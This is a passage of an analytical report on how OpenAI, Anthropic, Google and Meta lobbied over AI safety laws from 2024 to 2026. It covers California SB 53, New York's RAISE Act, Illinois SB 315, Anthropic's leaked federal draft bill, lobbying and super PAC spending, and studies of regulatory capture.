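Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size.

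SB 53 has no shutdown duty, no general duty of reasonable care and no requirement for an outside audit. Wiener himself said in a California State Senate press release that it "codifies" voluntary commitments the companies had already made. In its endorsement, Anthropic welcomed the bill's use of disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, it had proposed that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

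Critics thought the legislature had given away too much. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that, after the technology industry lobbied them, lawmakers weakened the bill and traded away provisions on safety and liability. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) examined late amendments that narrowed who could claim protection. The new protections in the final text cover employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another department who discovers something dangerous has to rely on older, more general law.

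In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. It would have forbidden them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote on X that the bill seemed too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. This was a strange objection to a bill with a $100 million threshold, and its sponsor, Alex Bores, rejected it. Opponents of SB 1047 had made a similar argument in 2024, when Anthropic assured Newsom that a $100 million threshold would largely exempt smaller companies.

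Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature replace much of it with text like California's. The amended law has no ban on unreasonably risky releases, and it caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

### Amodei's account and the critics'

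In the early December 2026 post that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei also explained why the laws took the form they did. He wrote that Anthropic concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company was neutral on it. Anthropic, with about 500 employees, did not count as large. According to Amodei, all the companies that did count hated the bill far more than they disliked ordinary legislation. He says he wrote much of the amendment letter himself and then tried to get other companies to soften their opposition. He believes he nearly succeeded, but they decided that even the amended bill was too strict.

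Amodei gives a similar account of SB 53. He says Anthropic drafted a stronger text, which became one of the inputs to the bill, and Wiener then had to compromise until at least one other large company would be neutral. Amodei rejects the accusation that Anthropic backed a watered-down law, arguing that it got what it could and said at the time that more should follow.

The 2024 letters support part of this account. Anthropic told the legislature that its changes could broaden support for the bill. It also wrote in August 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in perhaps two or three years, once people knew more about which precautions worked, and that prediction has held up well. Just under two years later, Anthropic proposed a framework with outside evaluation and a way to stop releases.

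But in 2024 Anthropic argued that the original enforcement powers were a bad idea because officials would probably choose the wrong precautions. It did not present its amendments as a reluctant concession to other companies. Amodei's later account emphasises what was politically possible, so someone who read only that account might not realise that Anthropic had opposed the strictest parts of the bill on their merits. The amendments also failed as a political bargain, as he concedes. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter sent after the legislature had made them.

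The histories of SB 1047 and RAISE make Amodei's theory about neutrality more plausible. Both bills passed their legislatures in a strict form. Then, under pressure from the industry, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Governor Hochul had RAISE rewritten. Two cases don't prove that no strict bill could have survived, and Newsom may have meant what he wrote about small models. Amodei doesn't name the company that had to be satisfied over SB 53 or the provisions it wanted removed, so that part of his account can't be checked.

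The texts support the critics' claim that the laws became weaker. SB 53 is even weaker than the framework Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Under that framework, companies would publish safety plans, the state would punish dishonesty about them, and a company whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability. SB 53 contains versions of the first two provisions but not the third. Anthropic had told Newsom that with transparency alone, companies could declare "very weak" safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

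Winshell reports that industry pressure weakened SB 53, and Amodei writes that Wiener had to weaken it to satisfy a large company. They disagree mainly over whether Anthropic deserves blame for accepting the result. If Amodei is right, a large AI company got a safety law weakened against its author's wishes. That is most of what Carpenter and Moss require for corrosive capture, though it doesn't prove that the stronger version would have served the public better. Amodei competes with the companies he is describing, so his account is not enough evidence by itself, but Winshell's reporting and OpenAI's letters support it.

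### Illinois, liability and Massachusetts

Illinois went further in 2026. Its law, SB 315, has nearly the same definitions and duties as the other two, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. It also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, which is the first such requirement in the United States (details in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). Passing the audit would show that a company followed its own safety plan, but not that the plan was good enough.

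The companies helped to shape this law and supported it. Schweikert reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that legislators modelled it on the California and New York laws "at the urging of industry lobbyists", who wanted a de facto national standard. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism". If several states pass matching laws, companies get uniform rules without waiting for Congress. Two years earlier, OpenAI had told Wiener that the states should leave regulation of frontier models to the federal government. By 2026, it was promoting the mildest kind of state law then in force.

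According to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed in May. Capitol News Illinois reported that both also testified for it. Supporting the bill carried little political risk, since the Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House passed it unanimously. Still, the law requires an audit that California and New York do not, and both companies will have to pay for one.

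They will not have to do so soon. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, but safety plans and audits are not required until January 2028. SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026. Tech Jack Solutions, a minor trade site, reported that amendments negotiated with Anthropic, the safety group Secure AI, a state agency and Senate Republicans delayed the law and clarified that it created no civil liability. It did not report who wanted which change. Amodei credits Anthropic with a key role in passing what he considers the strongest such law in the country. Anthropic may have played that role and also wanted the delay.

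OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed openly about liability. In April 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI supported another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harm. Anthropic opposed it. A developer would have qualified for protection if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. For SB 1047, Anthropic had proposed giving companies wide freedom over their safety plans but allowing them to be sued if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe. Under SB 3444, by contrast, publishing reports would have helped to shield a company that had been careless but not reckless.

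Of everything in OpenAI's record, its support for SB 3444 best fits the view that it wants weak rules. A company that fears catastrophe might reasonably prefer regulation to lawsuits, since courts act only after the damage is done. But the regulation would have to be strong enough to replace the threat of being sued, and a requirement to publish a report is not strong enough. The bill also would not have done much to limit competition, because it would have shielded developers of the most expensive models from lawsuits without raising anyone else's costs.

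The companies also split over a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that the proposal put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI. The evaluators would examine the models' dangers, whereas the auditors in Illinois check compliance. OpenAI's position on the Massachusetts proposal matches its advice to the states in July to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. The proposal was stricter than what Anthropic had asked for, since Anthropic's own framework would have required a risk report only every six months.

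### What the record supports

| Company | Law or bill | Position | Change requested or main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | EU AI Act, 2022 | Supported the aim, sought lighter rules | No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose models; easier safety updates |
| Meta | EU code of practice, 2025 | Refused to sign | Legal uncertainty; went beyond the Act |
| xAI | EU code of practice, 2025 | Signed the safety chapter only | Objected to the rest, especially on copyright |
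| Anthropic | SB 1047, 2024 | Conditional, then cautious support | Less enforcement before harm; no new agency; liability afterwards |
| OpenAI | SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Federal rules instead |
| Google | SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Would make California a bad place to develop AI |
| Meta | SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Standards did not exist; duties on open-source providers |
| Anthropic | SB 53, 2025 | Endorsed | A stronger draft, by Amodei's account |
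| OpenAI | SB 53, 2025 | Did not endorse | Accept the EU code or a federal agreement as compliance |
| Anthropic | RAISE Act, 2025 | Welcomed the amended law | Clark objected to the original's breadth and fines |
| OpenAI | RAISE Act, 2025 | Welcomed the amended law | Federal legislation |
| OpenAI | SB 3444, 2026 | Supported | None known; the bill limited liability |
| Anthropic | SB 3444, 2026 | Opposed | Companies should stay accountable |
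| OpenAI | SB 315, 2026 | Supported | Consistency with other states |
| Anthropic | SB 315, 2026 | Supported | Took part in talks that delayed the main duties |
| Anthropic | Massachusetts proposal, 2026 | Supported | None known |
| OpenAI and Google | Massachusetts proposal, 2026 | At odds with Anthropic | Independent evaluations every four months |

The opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta to SB 1047 is evidence against the view that they wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. The bill would have been a poor barrier to competitors, because its $100 million threshold meant that it bound hardly anyone except the large companies. But a company that wanted a better barrier could have asked the legislature to lower the threshold or remove the exemption for cheap modifications. None of the letters described here contains such a request, and Anthropic asked for changes in the opposite direction.

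OpenAI's record fits the weak-rules reading much more closely. It sought lighter treatment from the EU, opposed SB 1047, the strictest Californian bill, outright, and supported state laws once they mostly required companies to publish and report information. OpenAI may have sincerely objected to SB 1047's design, since a national risk is a good reason for national rules. That explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI had spent the next two years pressing Congress for an equally strict federal law. Its June 2026 blueprint was not as strict, because it would give nobody the power to block a release. The Illinois audit is the main evidence against the weak-rules reading.

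Google and Meta never asked for strict rules in these disputes, so their opposition isn't evidence of hypocrisy. Meta's complaint about open-source obligations served its commercial interest, but the problem was real, and Mozilla and its co-signatories also raised it while supporting the bill's aims. Google's 2024 position is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for a compulsory test before release. Google may have changed its mind as models became more capable, or Hassabis may prefer an industry-funded body to one that answers to a state attorney general.

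Anthropic is the hardest to classify. In 2024 it bargained for weaker enforcement, as a company that wanted weak rules would, but then backed a bill that most of the industry still opposed. In every state dispute that divided the companies, it supported the stricter rule. But until 2026 the laws it supported required little more than it already did voluntarily, so it lost little by supporting them except goodwill among investors and officials. Amodei attributes some of the hostility from parts of the government to Anthropic's work on state bills. If he is right, that work has done the company real harm. The Massachusetts proposal is a better test, because it would add to Anthropic's workload as well as its rivals'. But Anthropic already has staff and experience in writing risk reports, so it might find the requirement easier to meet than its competitors would.

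## What have the companies sought in Washington, and what have they spent?

The state laws that OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape would lose most of their force if Congress overrode them. Since 2025 the White House and members of Congress have tried several times to override them, usually with support from AI companies or their investors.

### Attempts to override state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, and offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules in their place. Andreessen Horowitz wanted this provision, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to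 keep it.

Anthropic fought the freeze. On 5 June, Amodei published an essay in the New York Times urging Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate removed the freeze on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, but that margin exaggerates the opposition. Two days earlier, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had agreed on a five-year version, and after Blackburn withdrew from the deal, almost no senator wanted to be on the losing side.

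Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption that autumn, this time as part of the annual defence bill, and failed. President Trump signed an executive order in December instead. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

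Supporters of preemption argue that a company selling one product nationwide can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules, and that start-ups are the least able to. This argument is reasonable for state laws on the uses of AI, such as hiring, which can affect a company of any size. It is much weaker for the frontier laws that California, New York and Illinois later passed, since those exempt small developers and share much of their text.

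The large companies' support for the freeze on state rules is evidence against the view that they wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Fifty overlapping state laws would burden a start-up far more than Google, so companies with that aim should have welcomed them. Their support fits very well with the view that they wanted weak rules, because the freeze would have removed state rules for a decade without replacing them.

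The next attempt came on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft.

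Six days after the draft appeared, Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), the federal law would have to be at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own framework. Anthropic has never opposed preemption altogether. Amodei wrote in his June 2025 essay that a federal transparency standard could supersede state laws once Congress had adopted it. A year later, Anthropic's conditions for preemption also included outside testing and a way to stop releases.

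Amodei has since described 2025 and 2026 as years spent mainly on defence. In the December 2026 post that 凤凰网 translated, he wrote that Anthropic put substantial resources into resisting several attempts at preemption, mostly in private. Outsiders can't check what Anthropic did in private, but its public opposition is on record and set it against the White House and most of its industry.

### What the lobbying filings contain

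Companies must tell Congress every quarter how much they spend on federal lobbying. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives these figures for the second quarter of 2026.

| Company | Lobbying, April to June 2026 | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | down 15% |
| Oracle | $2 million | not given |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | up 26% |
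| Nvidia | $1.25 million | not given |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | up almost 18% |

Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending to $3.53 million in the first half of the year, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the same period, roughly as much as in earlier years. Meta remained the biggest spender in Big Tech in the third quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

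Trade associations add to these sums. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in first-quarter spending by 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 22 per cent more than in the second. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the table's figures for the same companies add up to $4.4 million, so the two series shouldn't be combined.

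It is hard to tell from these totals which rules a company wants. Filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but not its positions, and OpenAI and Anthropic listed copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement as well as cybersecurity. The totals don't separate money spent on winning a Pentagon contract from money spent on weakening a safety bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But POGO noted that some of the companies favour more oversight, and one of them has spent heavily on candidates who do too.

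### Leading the Future and Public First Action

Campaign money is easier to interpret, because the groups that receive it usually announce what they want. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given a total of more than $180 million to political groups tied to the industry before the 2026 midterm elections. These groups were super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, and non-profits that don't have to name their donors.

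The donors were paying for opposite results, although Campaign Legal Center treats their spending as one industry buying influence. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025 with money from Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, campaigns for a single national AI policy and against state regulation. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Public First Action, a non-profit led by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one, supports candidates who want AI safeguards and opposes preempting state laws without a strong federal one. Anthropic reportedly gave it $40 million, and Amodei has written that the company funded a counterweight to Leading the Future.

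Anthropic's reported gift is more than eleven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. It equals about five hours of revenue at the rate Bloomberg reported that summer, so it isn't a large financial sacrifice. If Campaign Legal Center's total includes the gift, the other donors gave about $140 million, three and a half times Anthropic's gift, though some of that may not have gone to Leading the Future.

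OpenAI's position on state regulation is harder to determine, because its press releases and its president's donations suggest different views. Brockman donated his own money, and a company isn't responsible for everything its president funds. But he is a co-founder and one of OpenAI's most senior executives, and Leading the Future's aims resemble what OpenAI asked the White House for in March 2025. Those aims are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois audit law.

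Leading the Future's donors paid to defeat politicians who write strict bills, which fits the weak-rules reading under the spending test set out at the start. Anthropic's gift fits the sincere reading and the moat reading about equally well, because the candidates it helped wanted rules that would bind Anthropic but might bind its rivals more tightly.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. Leading the Future had named him its first target the previous November. By late February it had spent $1.1 million on ads against him, and Public First Action's network was spending $450,000 to support him, according to TechCrunch. He lost the Democratic primary in June.

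The AI industry's advertisements may not have caused Bores's defeat. The seat was open, and any of several well-known candidates might have beaten him without the industry's help. The attack also brought him national coverage, which a state assemblyman rarely gets, and he could tell voters and donors that technology billionaires were afraid of him. Because the race can't be rerun without the advertisements, nobody can say how many votes they moved, or even be sure that they lost him votes overall.

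The result wasn't a vote on AI policy either. The best-known advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software the immigration authorities use. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's funders, co-founded Palantir. The cryptocurrency industry did much the same in 2024, when its super PAC spent about $10 million on advertisements against the Senate candidate Katie Porter that had little to do with cryptocurrency. Campaign Legal Center says the AI donors are following that industry's methods. This method depends on other politicians noticing what happened to a law's author, rather than on voters coming to share the industry's opinion of the law.

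So the effect on other legislators may matter more than the effect on Bores. Even a state senator who isn't convinced that money beat Bores could be put off sponsoring a strict AI bill by a small chance of facing several million dollars in hostile advertising. This effect is hard to detect because the evidence would be bills that nobody introduced. Some legislators were not deterred, since the Massachusetts proposal is stricter than anything New York passed. But they could also expect help from Anthropic's side, and the deterrent might have been stronger without Public First Action.

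Bores lost despite Anthropic's money, and it isn't clear how much the money helped him. Anthropic's Jack Clark had criticised Bores's original RAISE bill as too broad, yet a group that Anthropic funded later supported Bores. That would be strange if Anthropic's main aim were to punish legislators who write strict laws.

Governor Hochul had the RAISE Act rewritten six months before Bores lost the primary, and Leading the Future's side may have gained more from that rewrite than from his defeat. Persuading a governor probably costs less than defeating a candidate, and it changed the law directly.

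### Anthropic's draft federal bill

The two funds' rivalry made Anthropic look like the company that wanted strong rules, which is partly why its draft bill caused so much anger. Anthropic had been circulating the confidential text among congressional offices before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) quotes the company telling reporters that the bill "represents the proposals outlined" in its June framework.

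Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the companies' models. A company could pay its own evaluator if the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluator would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act would set standards and license them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before 2008, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities.

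The draft left out the protections against lenient evaluators that Anthropic had suggested in its public framework. According to Hashim, the draft would also never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model.

Blocking a model would be difficult. Stanciuc reported that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court. Hashim adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not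 tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, but nobody has tried yet. The evaluator can't show that anyone is preparing an attack, so the developer's lawyers would argue that the risk isn't imminent. The department would need to build its own case about a model it knows mostly through an evaluator that the developer chose. The judge would hear in detail how a block would hurt the company's customers. A court might still order the block, but the developer would have good arguments at every stage.

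The preemption clause hurt Anthropic's reputation even more. The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though not those on child safety or civil rights. Hashim says the FRONTIER Act treats most state laws much the same way, but that Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

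The clause also conflicted with Anthropic's work in the states. The leaked version would apparently have overridden the independent evaluations in the Massachusetts proposal that Anthropic supported, and the Illinois audit that Amodei counts among the company's achievements. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that anyone who preempts state safety laws should at least create a federal regime that can change over time. The draft would have left new rules to Congress, which had not passed any.

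Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on the security of AI companies and on the risks of AI that automates AI research. But he still saw it as a case of Anthropic's business interests overriding its concern for safety.

### The replies from Cimino and Amodei

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement with objections. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Some ideas, he said, such as those in Amodei's September essay on slowing down, were too new for the company to have drafted as legislation.

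Cimino wrote that Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should preempt state safety laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard. In 2025, however, Amodei had been willing to accept a transparency standard, which is not a very strong one. Cimino said that any preemption should be "scalpel-like" and that Anthropic would revise the text so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down.

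He defended the use of courts by comparing AI with workplace safety, where officials can ask a judge to act quickly in an emergency. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are limited in size, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop the model first and argue afterwards. The comparison also supports the critics on a narrower point because, as Mowshowitz notes, a judge can issue a temporary order under the workplace law before the company has received notice.

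Cimino defended the risk threshold by saying it came from California law. The numbers match, but California uses them to define the risks a developer must plan for and report on, while Anthropic's draft used them to help determine when the government could block a model. A threshold that is sensible for planning and reporting can be much too high for an emergency power. Under the draft, officials would have no authority to stop a model likely to kill 40 people. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to revisit the thresholds.

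In the December post, Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes, packaging the text so that it looked like a complete bill and making the preemption language too broad. He said he had not read the text because Anthropic wasn't making a serious push to pass it. If it had been, he wrote, he would have read every word twice, as he had with SB 1047, and spent weeks in Washington talking to members of Congress. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports his view that the team had gone beyond its intended task and that Anthropic's position had not changed.

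His explanation is believable, and it makes the draft weaker evidence of what Amodei personally wants, but it raises a different worry about the company. If his staff wrote this text without close supervision, they moved towards weaker evaluators and a harder test for blocking, both of which suited their employer. This can happen without anyone intending capture, because people who work for a company see its problems every day and naturally draft with them in mind.

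In the same post, Amodei wrote that Anthropic advocates the same things in its public documents as it does everywhere else, but his own admission about preemption is a counterexample.

A month before the leak, Carney (2026) argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big business doesn't need to capture rules it created. The leak showed a company writing the rules itself. But Carney worries that AI companies will write rules that burden others, whereas this draft mostly protected the company from the government and would have done little to keep out competitors. Of the evidence on Anthropic, the draft best supports the weak-rules reading.

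Another explanation for the parts that limit officials' power is that Anthropic feared the executive branch, and by October it had good reason to. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company that a capricious executive branch had targeted.

### The June 2026 restrictions

At the start of that summer, no statute authorized the federal government to license AI models. A June executive order created only a "voluntary framework" for companies to give officials access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

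On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. The next day it published the framework that asked governments for a way to block dangerous releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls let the department forbid the transfer of sensitive technology abroad without a licence. Congress did not design them as a safety test for software. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

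Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. If officials can take a model off the market three days after its launch, a careful company will ask for permission first, whatever the executive order calls the arrangement. The system lacks published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal, which are most of what makes licensing tolerable. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework.

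Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to stop dangerous models quickly, but he called the action against Fable 5 a terrible way to do it. He thought it had permanently damaged relations with allies and American technology's reputation for reliability. He would prefer a formal power that companies could challenge in court soon after officials used it. He and Anthropic are closer than their argument over the draft suggests, since both want a written procedure that involves judges. They disagree about whether the model should stay on sale while the judge decides.

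The June restrictions therefore make a sincere motive for the court requirement more plausible. A company that had just lost its main products for almost three weeks, without a public standard or a hearing, would want a judge to check the Commerce Department even if it cared a great deal about safety. The restrictions don't explain the self-certified evaluators. They also don't explain the override of state laws, since an unpredictable federal government is a reason to want states to have more authority.

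### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and company executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence.") Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later.

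Breaking a voluntary commitment isn't illegal in itself, although the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against a company that deceives the public about its promises. An accord like this is close to ideal for companies that want weak rules. They appear beside the president as responsible developers, help decide what the promises mean, and can cite the accord when Congress considers something stricter. Companies that wanted binding rules also had reason to sign, if only because refusing would have looked strange. Meta, which had rejected Europe's voluntary code, and Anthropic, which was asking for statutes, both signed, but that doesn't show that they want the same thing.

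The accord may also lead to law. It includes deadlines and outside auditors, which most earlier promises did not, and a later Congress could make these compulsory. The companies would then have to support or oppose a bill, and their choice would be better evidence about them than the signing ceremony was.

### Would a captured government act this way?

The government withdrew Anthropic's products, which it would not have done if Anthropic had captured it. The Pentagon had also blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting that in court when it published its June framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Amodei asked Congress for binding rules again on 30 November, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside the company.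 These events don't show whether Anthropic was trying to capture the federal government, but if it was, it had failed badly by the end of 2026.

The answer is less clear for OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. The administration gave them much of what they had asked for: an attack on state laws, voluntary arrangements instead of duties, and a venture capitalist, Sacks, as its AI adviser. This looks like the corrosive capture that Carpenter and Moss describe. But Trump's officials had their own reasons to dislike regulation, so they may have sided with the companies without being captured. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and the Federal Trade Commission sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic.

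The June restrictions helped Anthropic's competitors for 19 days, but that is little reason to think any of them asked for the restrictions.

Stigler's theory assumes that industries go to the government for favours. Fred McChesney, a legal scholar and economist, described the opposite in *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987): politicians threaten an industry, and the industry pays to be left alone. Events in Washington fit McChesney's account at least as well as Stigler's. Campaign Legal Center reports that AI companies joined the rush to give millions of dollars to Trump's inauguration after he dropped the customary limits on such gifts. Lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose sharply in the quarter after the Commerce Department's action, though the many AI bills before Congress could also explain the increase. An informal licensing system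 encourages this kind of spending because, when no published rule determines which models may stay on the market, every frontier company has a reason to keep officials friendly, even if it would prefer a published rule.

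## What have studies of industry influence on AI policy found?

Spending totals don't show what a company asked for or whether it got it. Since 2024 researchers have looked for better evidence by interviewing people who work on AI policy, coding news articles, reading company documents and counting the citations in comments to regulators. They mostly describe an industry resisting or softening rules. None of the studies discussed here shows that a government changed an AI rule because a company asked it to.

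### Channels of influence

Wei and colleagues asked which companies were influencing American AI policy, how they did it, and which outcomes would count as capture. Because much of this influence is private, they interviewed people likely to have seen it. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees included one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with experts from European organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

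The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers through funding, computing power or jobs | 10 |
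| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only what helps | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers' deference to executives' expertise or prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and other favours | 4 |

The experts gave several examples of agenda-setting. Companies tell policymakers that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or that safety and innovation conflict. They also publish voluntary safety policies, which one think-tank executive thought were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. California's later SB 53 is some evidence for this, since its sponsor said it codified voluntary commitments. The former congressional staffer said companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics,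 where the other side knows more and can always produce another number.

These counts measure how many experts thought a channel important, which may differ from how well it works. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention what is on it. The ranking dates from early 2024, when only four experts considered donations important, though another expected them to become so. AI companies and their investors have since put more than $180 million into political groups.

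### One hundred news articles

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure through the market, evasion of existing law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles from two sources.

The team drew the first 25 articles at random, but from a pool of 100 that the project's experts had picked as relevant over ten months of weekly meetings about capture. For the other 75, the team searched Google News for coverage around four events between late 2023 and early 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. From the 24,629 results, it kept only Reuters articles, filtered the headlines for words such as "OpenAI", "regulat" and "antitrust", removed irrelevant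 articles by hand, and sampled 75 of the remaining 181.

Two people coded each article, and they found 249 instances of the mechanisms in total. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The largest group was influence over knowledge and debate, which includes hyping a technology, playing down its harms and complaining of unfair treatment. Evasion of law came next. The coders found companies disregarding existing laws in 17 per cent of articles and misinterpreting them in 14 per cent. These were mostly laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

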